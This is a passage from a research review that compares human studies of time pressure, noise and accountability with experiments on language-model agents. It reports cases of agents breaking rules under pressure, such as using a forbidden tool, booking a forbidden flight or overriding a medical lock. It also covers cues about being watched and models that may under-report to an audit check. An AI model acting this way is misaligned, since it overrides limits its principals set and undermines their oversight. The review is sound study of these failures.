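| Progress checks | Monthly | Every second |

Each message combined levels from all five components. The senders also became more senior, starting with automated systems, and by the last message an agent faced a near deadline, enormous losses, constant monitoring and an order from a top executive. The benchmark's time-pressure score therefore can't isolate the deadline's effect.

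Across twelve models, average use of the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% under the six kinds of pressure, each of which raised the rate. The rate rose from 2% to 11% for OpenAI's o3 and from 4% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of this rise may come from repetition. The figure without pressure covers only the first round, while the figure with pressure counts any use of the forbidden tool over up to thirteen rounds, with the permitted tool failing throughout. Even if the messages had no effect, an agent with a 5% chance of breaking the rule in each round would break it at least once in about 49% of thirteen-round runs (1 − 0.95¹³).

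Sehwag and colleagues found that many models broke the rule immediately after a new message, which suggests the messages mattered. But a neutral message such as "please continue" might also have prompted another attempt. A control group given twelve neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having more chances.

### The flight to Tokyo

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured how well agents followed rules in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medical tasks. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request emphasised urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". Without the emphasis, it explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

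Both versions have the same arrival time and the same rule, so this pair comes closer to isolating urgency wording than anything in PropensityBench, but it is only one pair of transcripts. The medical example changes much more between versions. In the low-pressure version, a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever. In the high-pressure version, a patient is deteriorating in an isolated place, and the agent overrides a hardware lock to save them. That emergency could justify a different decision even without urgent wording.

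The main results combine impossible tasks, failing tools, high stakes and urgent language:

| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 55% | 61% → 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 47% | 66% → 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% → 40% | 48% → 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 33% | 12% → 12% |

Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o fits this description, but Gemini followed fewer rules and also achieved fewer goals. The success rate counts both goals that agents reached by breaking rules and justified refusals of impossible tasks, so it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

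Jiang and Tang also tried removing the pressure. One call to the model condensed the request and any tool errors into a neutral summary, and a second call planned from that summary alone. Gemini's rule-following then fell by 13 percentage points instead of 22, but GPT-4o's improved little, falling by 15 instead of 17. The summary removed urgent language and tool errors together, so the experiment doesn't show which removal helped.

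### A matched control, but no deadline

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, built EconSafeBench, a benchmark with better controls. It has 828 cases in which agents manage investments, set wages or make other economic decisions. Ling and colleagues kept the decision and the rule the same but varied the source of the pressure, which could be a performance target alone, a user asking the agent to break the rule, or another character, such as a manager, pushing it to do so.

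The eight models broke rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of the cases where they acted. With only a performance target, the range was 10% to 30%. Two models exceeded limits on investment size more than 90% of the time when they had a target for returns, but none of the eight did so when the user explicitly asked them to. Testing only explicit requests would not have revealed this weakness.

In a longer test, agents worked through 30 periods and could remember earlier ones. The target rose over time in one version and stayed the same in the other. Some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as the target rose. Agents in both versions made repeated decisions and kept their memories, so this comparison avoids the repetition problem in PropensityBench.

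However, Ling and colleagues used performance targets to create pressure, so they didn't test time pressure. Their design would suit a test in which one copy of an agent gets progressively shorter deadlines while another copy's deadlines stay the same.

A test of premature commitment would also need a different main measure, because the violation rate leaves out cases in which the agent takes no action. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 20 of 100 cases, follows it in 60 and does nothing in the other 20. Its violation rate is 20/80, or 25%. If pressure made it act in those 20 cases, and it followed the rule each time, the rate would fall to 20%. The agent would look safer, although it might have acted without the information it needed.

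### Breaking a rule is different from answering too soon

The agent that booked the flight to Tokyo knew the rule and had already looked for a permitted route, so asking another question or searching again was unlikely to help. Sehwag and colleagues found that, when asked directly, models almost always identified the forbidden tool as off limits. In these cases, pressure seems to have led agents to give less weight to a known rule rather than to stop gathering evidence too early.

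In the shop owner's case, asking a question would help, but learning more about the trains wouldn't make the flight permissible. Breaking a rule and answering too soon are separate failures, and an agent can do either without the other.

When a rule requires a check, an agent that skips it both breaks the rule and commits without information that might have changed its decision. For example, one of Jiang and Tang's travel rules requires the user's confirmation before an expensive or risky action, and one of their medical rules requires a physician to verify a prescription. But the overall scores combine these rules with others, such as budget limits. A more direct measure of premature commitment would be how often agents skip these checks in otherwise identical tasks with and without an urgent sentence.

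## Noise in the room and irrelevant text in the prompt

Unlike a deadline, background noise gives a person or an agent no reason to decide sooner, since they lose no more by waiting in a noisy room than in a quiet one. In Kruglanski's theory, noise still raises the need for closure because it makes thinking unpleasant. If irrelevant text made language models commit earlier, that change would be easier to judge than a response to urgency, because irrelevant text doesn't make an early answer more useful.

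### A mock jury and a noisy printer

In *Motivated Resistance and Openness to Persuasion in the Presence or Absence of Prior Information*, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) studied how noise affects persuasion. In their second experiment, 74 students took part in a mock jury. All the students read about a legal case, and some also received a legal analysis that favored one side. The analysis gave them an informational base, meaning enough evidence or argument to form an opinion before the discussion started. The other students started the discussion without one.

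Each student gave an initial verdict and then discussed the case with a fellow juror who argued for the other side. For some students a computer printer ran noisily during the experiment, and for others it was silent. The students then judged the case again, and the researchers measured how far their verdicts had shifted:

| | Printer running | Printer silent |
|---|---|---|
| With the legal analysis | 1.48 | 3.04 |
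| Without the legal analysis | 4.64 | 3.23 |

In the quiet condition, the analysis barely affected how far students shifted. Noise roughly halved the shift among students who had the analysis and increased it by 44% among those who didn't.

Seizing and freezing together predict this reversal. Freezing alone would explain only the first row of the table, where students had the analysis and so already had a verdict to freeze on. Seizing alone would explain only the second row, where students lacked the analysis and could seize on the other juror's verdict.

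Kruglanski, Webster and Klem also ruled out arousal and bad mood as explanations for the noise's effect. Irritation doesn't readily explain why the same noise made students either stubborn or quick to give in depending on what they had read, though it might cause either reaction. In a third experiment, the researchers found a similar pattern without noise when they compared people with high and low scores on a need-for-closure questionnaire. Reduced mental capacity is harder to rule out. A student who can't follow the other juror's argument over the noise might fall back on the legal analysis if there is one, and on the other juror's verdict if there isn't.

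The experiment had only 74 students in four groups, an average of 18.5 per group, so a few unusual students could have changed a group's mean noticeably. For students without the analysis, the degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people a comparison includes, also don't fit the group sizes. This could be a misprint, but it affects the more surprising half of the reversal, in which noise made people easier to persuade.

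### What could count as noise for a model?

The nearest equivalent of the printer would be text in the prompt that has nothing to do with the task, such as an irrelevant sentence, a long unrelated document, a string of garbled words, or the output of a tool that an agent used for something else. Garbled words resemble the printer most closely because they contain nothing that a model could treat as evidence. Unrelated tool output is probably the most common kind, since agents accumulate a lot of it.

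Researchers have studied irrelevant text mainly for its effect on accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) showed that it could substantially reduce accuracy on arithmetic problems. Obviously meaningless text affects newer models much less. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 for GPT-5.5.

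Accuracy on individual questions changed more than these averages show. On one broad multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26 points on the tenth of questions where the made-up words did the most harm, after a correction for chance variation. On other questions it rose. Even ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers, and each raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others.

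For most of the eight models, the gains and losses in accuracy from meaningless text nearly cancelled out. If the text had made models settle for hasty answers, losses should have outnumbered gains. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on two of the benchmarks. This looks more like a random disturbance than a consistent push towards early answers. However, the researchers scored only whether answers were right, so they could have missed a change in how readily the models answered.

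### Text that looks relevant

Irrelevant text does more harm when a model could mistake it for part of the problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and all but one model did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

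When asked to rate the problems without solving them, the models rated those with the extra passage 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale. A model that underestimates a problem's difficulty might stop working on it too soon, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 61% of replies included one without the passage and 55% with it. The models may have worked less on the problem, or only shown less of their work.

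*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test of similarity, in which a model had to find a particular code in a long text. Other codes in the same format did not reduce accuracy as long as they had clearly different labels, such as "backup code". But when one of fifty distractors was easy to confuse with the right code, accuracy fell from 100% to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. Each condition had only 15 trials, so the percentages are rough, but a drop from 15 correct answers to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

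*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of irrelevant text on eleven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 with clean prompts, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat history and 48.0 with a distractor written to resemble the question. On a set of retail tasks that required tools, its score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with a random document and to 40.0 with a random chat history. Perhaps the model treated the unrelated chat as part of its conversation with the customer. Leftover tool output may cause similar trouble, because it also looks like part of an agent's current work.

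The largest drop in the study, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, is due in large part to how the scores were averaged. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to the lowest scores, and this model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large drop of about 45%.

A plausible but irrelevant paragraph can mislead a model about the problem in a way that a printer's noise can't mislead a juror about the facts of a case. Distractors do more harm the more they look like evidence, as we would expect if models were using the wrong information. This pattern is weak evidence about whether they were cutting their thinking short.

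Irrelevant text can also interfere without offering a rival answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five small open models completing sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". When the prompt began with "Computers are useful", the models gave less support to "Berlin", although their internal information about Germany was essentially intact. They traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads shifted some of their attention from the sentence about Germany to the one about computers, and then contributed less to the right answer and more to words related to computers.

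Kukreja and colleagues partly reversed the damage by stopping about ten attention heads in each model from attending to the irrelevant text, which recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four other tasks. The models were predicting the next word and had no opportunity to think for longer or ask a question, so the explanation doesn't involve anything like a wish to stop thinking.

### Less checking after the first answer

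The best evidence for something like closure comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which tested five reasoning models on the same problems in different contexts. In one condition, the problem came after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data. In another, it came after an unrelated problem the model had already answered.

The Shakespeare text shortened the models' reasoning. On 400 Olympiad-level math problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 tokens of reasoning without the plays and 16,415 with them, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning fell by only 14% and its accuracy by 2.5 points. The largest reduction in reasoning in the study, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after answering one unrelated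 question. Its accuracy there fell by less than one point, so a large part of the omitted reasoning may have been unnecessary.

Rodionov and colleagues also looked at where the reasoning got shorter. Using an easier set of math problems, they found the point at which each model first stated a possible answer. The table shows the average number of tokens before and after that point, without and then with the Shakespeare text:

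| Model | Up to the first possible answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 (−12%) | 2,624 → 1,677 (−36%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 (−10%) | 4,115 → 2,029 (−51%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 (−3%) | 1,273 → 589 (−54%) |

The models reached a first answer only slightly sooner but spent far less time checking it for mistakes. In Kruglanski's terms, this looks more like freezing than seizing, though the comparison is loose because the models received no new evidence to discount.

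A follow-up experiment gives more evidence that the surrounding text caused the early stopping. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "but", which often introduces a doubt, appeared in 46% of the continuations without the extra text and in 20% with it.

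The model also expressed more confidence in identical reasoning when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Of the solutions originally written after the Shakespeare text, it gave its top confidence rating to 41% when that text was absent and 85% when 16,000 tokens of it were present. This resembles the high confidence that Kruglanski expects after a shallow search. But the model nearly always chose between the two highest ratings, so the shift was from "highly likely" to "almost certain".

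Gemma 4 31B behaved differently in the same follow-up. Shakespeare text left its rate of finishing at 16%, while an earlier chat turn raised it to 33%. But Gemma had checked its answers much less when it solved whole problems after the plays, so the two experiments don't fully agree for this model.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the extra text acts like unpleasant noise. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, two models shortened their reasoning by about as much. The lemmas weren't chosen to help with the problems, but they were on the same subject, so the length of the prompt may matter more than the irrelevance of the added text. Training may also explain the effect. If models learned to check their work mostly in short prompts, they could do it less often in long ones without having anything like a motive.

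A fine-tuning experiment by Rodionov and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a small Olmo model further on examples that included irrelevant text. Before this training, the model wrote 29% less reasoning when the prompt contained 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Afterward, it wrote only 2% less. Its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with the text than without it, even though its reasoning was nearly as long.

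Forcing a model to check again gave a similar result. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that Gemma had written after the Shakespeare text. Its accuracy on the Olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them before the second check. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them. The extra check should have helped about as much in both cases if early stopping were the only problem, so irrelevant text seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent.

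Distractors that look relevant lengthen reasoning instead. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning, and got fewer answers right, as distractors became more similar to the question. Their output also became more uncertain as the number of these similar distractors increased. A model may have to work through a plausible paragraph to determine that it doesn't help, whereas it can rule out a passage of Shakespeare in one sentence. An experimenter who used only one kind of text could therefore conclude either that noise shortens reasoning or that it lengthens it, depending on the text.

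### Does irrelevant text change how often models hold back?

Few experiments on irrelevant text let the model decline to answer. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, allowed "I don't know" as a reply to 999 yes-or-no questions. They tested three small open models on questions asked alone and after 5 to 20 turns of conversation. One kind of conversation consisted of procedural confirmations unrelated to the question, a reasonable stand-in for background noise.

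As this filler got longer, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to reply "I don't know" rather than give a wrong answer, which is the opposite of what a need for closure would predict. DeepSeek-7B became less likely to do so, but its share of correct answers relative to wrong ones also rose steeply. It had started from only 14% correct and 42% "I don't know", so the filler may have helped it do the task properly rather than made it more willing to commit.

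*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) found that random passages made models much more likely to abstain on all but one of its datasets. Abstaining is sensible when the model is supposed to answer from a passage that has nothing to do with the question.

Partly relevant text has the opposite effect. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstained less when given retrieved documents, and often answered wrongly when the documents didn't contain enough information. *CLADE* (2026) isolates the problem more precisely by comparing pages that don't mention the answer at all with pages that give only its broader category. For example, a page might say that a patient had bacterial pneumonia when the question asks which type.

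| Model | Abstained, answer not mentioned | Abstained, only the category given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| Granite | 75.0% | 43.3% |

Many of the additional answers were wrong. Some of the difference comes from the questions, because the models also guessed wrong more often on the ones with a category page when they were given no page. Still, *CLADE* attributes the drop in abstention to the page itself. A little relevant information seems to make these models more likely to answer than unrelated text does.

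If the "noise" in an experiment's prompt contains anything relevant to the question, a model may answer more readily because it seems to have more information. An experimenter could then mistake the effect of weak evidence for the effect of noise.

### Telling closure from distraction

Suppose the shop owner's prompt begins with several pages of weather records left over from another task. If the records merely distract the model, it should make more mistakes in its script, such as misspelling a column name, but ask which field identifies a customer about as often as it would without them. If they produce something like a need for closure, the model would ask fewer questions, inspect the list less before writing the script, and revise the script less readily when the owner mentions the married couples.

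A distracted model might ask fewer questions because it fails to notice that the request is ambiguous, so fewer questions alone wouldn't show a need for closure. Comparing clear and unclear requests would help, since distraction should make the model worse at telling them apart (a lower d′), whereas a need for closure should mainly lower its threshold for answering.

A failure to revise is ambiguous in the same way, since the model might have lost track of the owner's correction among the weather records. The experimenter could ask it afterward what the owner said about married couples. If it can repeat the correction but has kept matching by email, forgetting is a less likely cause. Even then, the model might have kept the script because it judged the change unnecessary. A stricter test would look for the reversal seen in the jury experiment, where noise had opposite effects on people who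 had a basis for an opinion and people who didn't. Ordinary distraction wouldn't obviously produce that reversal in a model.

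## Being answerable for a judgment

Deadlines, noise and fatigue push people towards early answers. Having to answer for a judgment can have the opposite effect, because people who expect questions about a decision have a reason to look for its weak points first. If language models reacted similarly, adding "My manager will review this" to a prompt might offset a sentence that conveys urgency. In people, though, the effect depends on who the reviewer is and when the thinking happens, and accountability sometimes makes judgments worse.

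### Accountability and first impressions

In 1983, Kruglanski and Freund reported that fear of evaluation weakened first impressions, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a similar result for legal decisions. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that people who expected to justify their decision about a case showed no primacy effect and remembered the evidence better. The better memory suggests that accountability changed how people read the case as well as what they said about it, because someone who only wanted to look fair could have moved their verdict towards the middle without taking in more of the evidence. Other experimenters have since found primacy effects that accountability did not reduce.

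Accountability can also offset fatigue. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students tired from an exam showed a stronger primacy effect, but not when they had to answer for their impressions.

This result suggests that the tired students could have thought further but normally didn't. Expecting a review doesn't restore energy, so if fatigue had made careful thinking impossible, they would have kept relying on first impressions even when they were accountable. Fatigue may still have reduced their capacity, though, if they made up for it by trying harder.

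### Who the reviewer is, and when the thinking happens

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested when accountability makes people more self-critical. They asked 325 participants about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views.

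Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before taking a position, and the other half took a position first. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the writer saw only one side of the issue and a 3 means that the writer acknowledged at least two, while higher scores require some account of how the sides relate. Positions also ran from 1 to 7, with 7 the most liberal:

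| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants wrote the most complex thoughts when they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know what their partner believed. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, in which people who don't know which objections to expect try to anticipate all of them. When participants knew their partner's politics, they moved their own positions towards the partner's instead.

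Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a position. Their thoughts became simpler than those of anonymous participants, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues cite similar behavior in an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, where decision makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board.

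The experiment shows that expecting to defend a position makes people's later thinking about it more one-sided. All the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they took a position, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people first hear about a review after deciding. Tetlock and Boettger add that people become self-critical only if they learn about the review before they see the evidence.

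The conformity result also differed somewhat from what Tetlock and colleagues predicted. Participants clearly shifted toward a known audience's view only if they had first spent several minutes thinking about the issues, and the shift shrank when the researchers controlled for the thoughts participants had listed. The researchers had expected people to adopt the audience's view to avoid thinking, in which case it shouldn't have mattered when they wrote down their thoughts. The participants who shifted may instead have reasoned their way to the audience's view. If models behave similarly, longer reasoning won't necessarily stop them from agreeing with a reviewer.

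None of the four issues has a correct answer, so the experiment can't show that complex thoughts led to better judgments. The differences are also modest, and even the highest average, 2.05, is below the score for clearly recognizing two sides. Because the participants leaned liberal, the experiment probably understates how far people will move towards a conservative audience's views.

Outside the laboratory, people usually have some idea of what their audience thinks. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, whose job is to read the public mood. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A language model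 may also be able to infer a reviewer's views, since the prompt often contains hints about what the user hopes to hear.

### When accountability makes judgment worse

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) organizes its review of the research around when accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or amplifies it. One bias it amplifies is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of a relevant one.

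Tetlock and Boettger demonstrated this with a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants predicted his grade point average, knowing that the university's average was about 3.0. Some also read that Robert was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In pretests, at least 80% of raters had judged such details useless for predicting grades. Half of the participants expected an interview about how they had used the information. The table shows how far predictions lay from 3.0, on average:

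| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours and evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant details reduced the effect of study hours by about 45% among participants who weren't accountable and by about 82% among those who were. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his tennis as a sign of high energy. A second task, about a therapy patient, gave much the same result.

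When the extra evidence pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than other participants, so they weren't just playing safe by staying near the average. They seem to have used all the evidence they had, good or bad. One could defend them by arguing that people normally mention things for a reason, and that someone who expects an interview has more cause to look for that reason. But the instructions told participants that they might not find the information useful.

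Dilution is close to the opposite of premature commitment, because people back away from a prediction that the evidence supports. A reviewer might therefore stop a model from guessing on unclear requests but also make it hesitate over clear ones, especially when the prompt contains leftover material from other tasks.

What the reviewer checks also matters. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which advises on managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) compare accountability for outcomes with accountability for process. People who answer for outcomes may manipulate the measure. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had grown, some managers changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth. People who answer for process may put their effort into looking rigorous, and an analyst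 can follow every guideline on paper and still make inaccurate judgments.

### The same conditions as prompts

Each of these conditions translates into a sentence that the shop owner could add to the request for a script. The table assumes that the model has the customer list, including the married couples who share an email address:

| Condition | What the owner writes | What the human results predict |
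|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's views unknown | "My colleague will ask you to explain your choices." | More questions and stated assumptions |
| Reviewer's views known | The same, plus "She thinks a shared email always means a duplicate." | A script that matches on email and no mention of the couples |
| Position already taken | The first sentence, sent after the model has written a script | A defense of that script when the owner brings up the couples |
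| Irrelevant details | The first sentence in a complete request that also describes the shop's opening hours | Unnecessary questions about a clear request |

In the second row, knowing the reviewer's opinion should make the model agree with the reviewer rather than take more care. But that opinion may also tell the model what the shop counts as a duplicate, so a model that follows it could be using the information. A better version would ask a question that the list can settle, such as whether two particular entries belong to the same person, and would use two reviewers with opposite opinions, as Tetlock and colleagues did. If the model's answer follows whichever reviewer it is told about, it is being sycophantic towards someone outside the conversation rather than reading the list.

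The distinction between thinking first and taking a position first has a fairly direct equivalent in models. A model that writes a chain of thought can consider objections before it answers, while one that must put its answer in the first line can only explain it afterward. If the human pattern carried over, mentioning a reviewer in the prompt would make the first model more careful and the second model's explanations more one-sided. An experiment that used only one format could easily miss the other effect.

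A model could also react to a reviewer without anything like the human motive. Under the earlier stopping rule, whether to answer depends partly on L, the harm from a wrong answer. A mention of review may raise L and favor asking, because it suggests that mistakes are serious, or it may lower L and favor answering, because it suggests that someone will catch mistakes before they do damage. A model that asks fewer questions because a colleague will check the script could therefore be making a sensible choice, but the prompt would have to specify what the colleague can still correct.

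Existing tests on models cover these conditions only partly, and none counts how often a model asks, checks, abstains or escalates. In one prompt from their coding experiments, for example, Deaconu and colleagues told the model that its work would be reviewed, but they scored the code rather than the model's willingness to ask about it. Four other studies more closely resemble particular parts of the human research.

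### Threats and tips

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Wharton School, tested whether threats and rewards improve accuracy. The researchers gave five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times with every wording. The threats included "If you get this wrong, I will report you to HR!" and promises to punch the model or kick a puppy. Other prompts offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or said the answer was very important to the user's career.

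On the science questions, only five comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, all involving two Gemini models. On the engineering questions, ten were significant, nine of them involving the same two models. The largest improvement, nearly 10 percentage points, came when Gemini 2.0 Flash was given a long story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. The story didn't help the other models in the same way, so the gain is probably peculiar to that model.

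One prompt clearly did harm. It was written as an email between two of the researchers, saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models became much less accurate on the engineering questions because they often responded to the email instead of answering the question. They seem to have been distracted by text that appeared to need a reply, rather than reacting to the threat.

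Meincke and colleagues also report large swings on individual questions, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. Chance alone could produce swings this large. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard error of about 14 points, so one or two swings of 36 points would be likely among 198 such questions.

The HR threat comes closest to accountability because it attaches a consequence to a mistake, but it concerns only the outcome, and the model doesn't have to justify its reasoning. A threat about wrong answers should make a cautious model decline more often, but the study measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where declining would have earned no credit. The results are good evidence that threats and tips don't reliably make these models more accurate, but they don't show whether threats change how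 readily a model commits. The models are also old, and a newer one might respond differently.

### Rewarding caution or confidence

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on caution. The study used a single open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which solved problems such as converting numbers between bases and working out the day of the week for a date. One prompt praised caution and rewarded hedging when the model was unsure, while another praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. Each prompt had 24 runs at a medium reasoning setting and 24 at a high one.

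At the medium setting, the model solved 15 problems whether the prompt praised caution or competence. At the high setting, it solved 19 with the caution prompt and 16 with the competence prompt. It hedged in three or four of 24 runs with the caution prompt and in one with the competence prompt. It gave four confident wrong answers with the caution prompt and eight with the competence prompt.

Hedging and confident errors are closer measures of commitment than accuracy is, but a hedged answer is still a commitment. The differences could also easily be due to chance, since a few runs account for all of them. There was no neutral prompt, so even if the difference in confident errors is real, it may be because praise for caution reduced them or because praise for confidence increased them.

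As with the medical safety prompt, a model that hedges more often may also simply be following an instruction, since the prompt rewards hedging. People in the accountability experiments got no such instruction. They expected to explain themselves to someone and worked out on their own that they should think about objections.

A second experiment in the same study used a cue that looks more like Tetlock's. The "watched" prompt said "your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps". It mentioned the review before the model started and didn't reveal the reviewer's views, and those are the conditions that made people self-critical. But the "unwatched" prompt told the model to "provide only the final answer, as briefly as possible", so the two prompts also differ in whether they ask for steps and whether they ask for brevity.

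The model's responses were more than 1,000 characters longer with the watched prompt than with the unwatched one. With the watched prompt, the model gave one fewer correct answer out of 24 at the medium setting and two more at the high setting. It made two confident errors at each setting, compared with four with the unwatched prompt. These differences in correct answers and confident errors are tiny, and the request to show steps could by itself explain the extra length. A test of the review's effect alone would need both prompts to ask for the same steps.

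Even then, the word "reviewed" might work by making the request look like a test. In another part of the study, with 50 runs per condition, exam-style wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters compared with casual requests for just the answer. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium setting and 12 at the high setting, but how much the reasoning lengthened on a given kind of problem was a poor predictor of how much accuracy improved. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a change in presentation more than in ability. Tetlock and Mellers raise a similar worry that people who answer for their process will work on appearing rigorous, although a model could produce the same text simply because exam questions usually come with worked solutions.

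### Praise, criticism and a toaster

People who expected an interview about Robert were slightly less confident in their predictions than people who didn't. Feedback had a different effect on the models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the study, three small open models did eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Some prompts began with criticism of the model's earlier answers, some with praise such as "You are a genius", and some with an irrelevant remark such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy."

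The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen option. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated:

| Opening | Average stated confidence | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
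| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three openings raised stated confidence and weakened its connection with internal confidence. Criticism raised stated confidence no more than irrelevant remarks about a toaster did, so most of the effect may come from having any extra sentence at the start. The increase is therefore weak evidence that criticism makes models defensive, as it can make people who have already taken a position. Praise raised confidence slightly more than the irrelevant remarks did, by 0.16 points, but the researchers compared each opening only with the original prompt.

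Explicitly asking the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities didn't significantly change the average rating or the correlation either.

This experiment measured stated confidence and can't show a change in commitment, because the standard prompt told models to pick the closest option even if they were unsure. The models also seem to have been base versions, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and converse with users. A chat model might respond more strongly to praise. The criticism referred to earlier answers that weren't in the prompt, so it was a poor substitute for a real reviewer's criticism.

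The result still matters for systems that use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to show its answer. If such a system required a rating of at least 9, an irrelevant opening sentence could lead it to show more answers even though the model had no new evidence. The system would commit more often because the sentence had raised the model's confidence ratings, not because the model was responding to accountability.

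### Checks that depend on what a model admits

A person who knows how an auditor chooses what to check can avoid scrutiny by reporting less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models do this when they explain their answers. A model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. In one example, a manager chooses between two job candidates, and the parts include their backgrounds and work experience and the job's demand for punctuality. An automatic check then changed one part at a time to test whether the answer changed.

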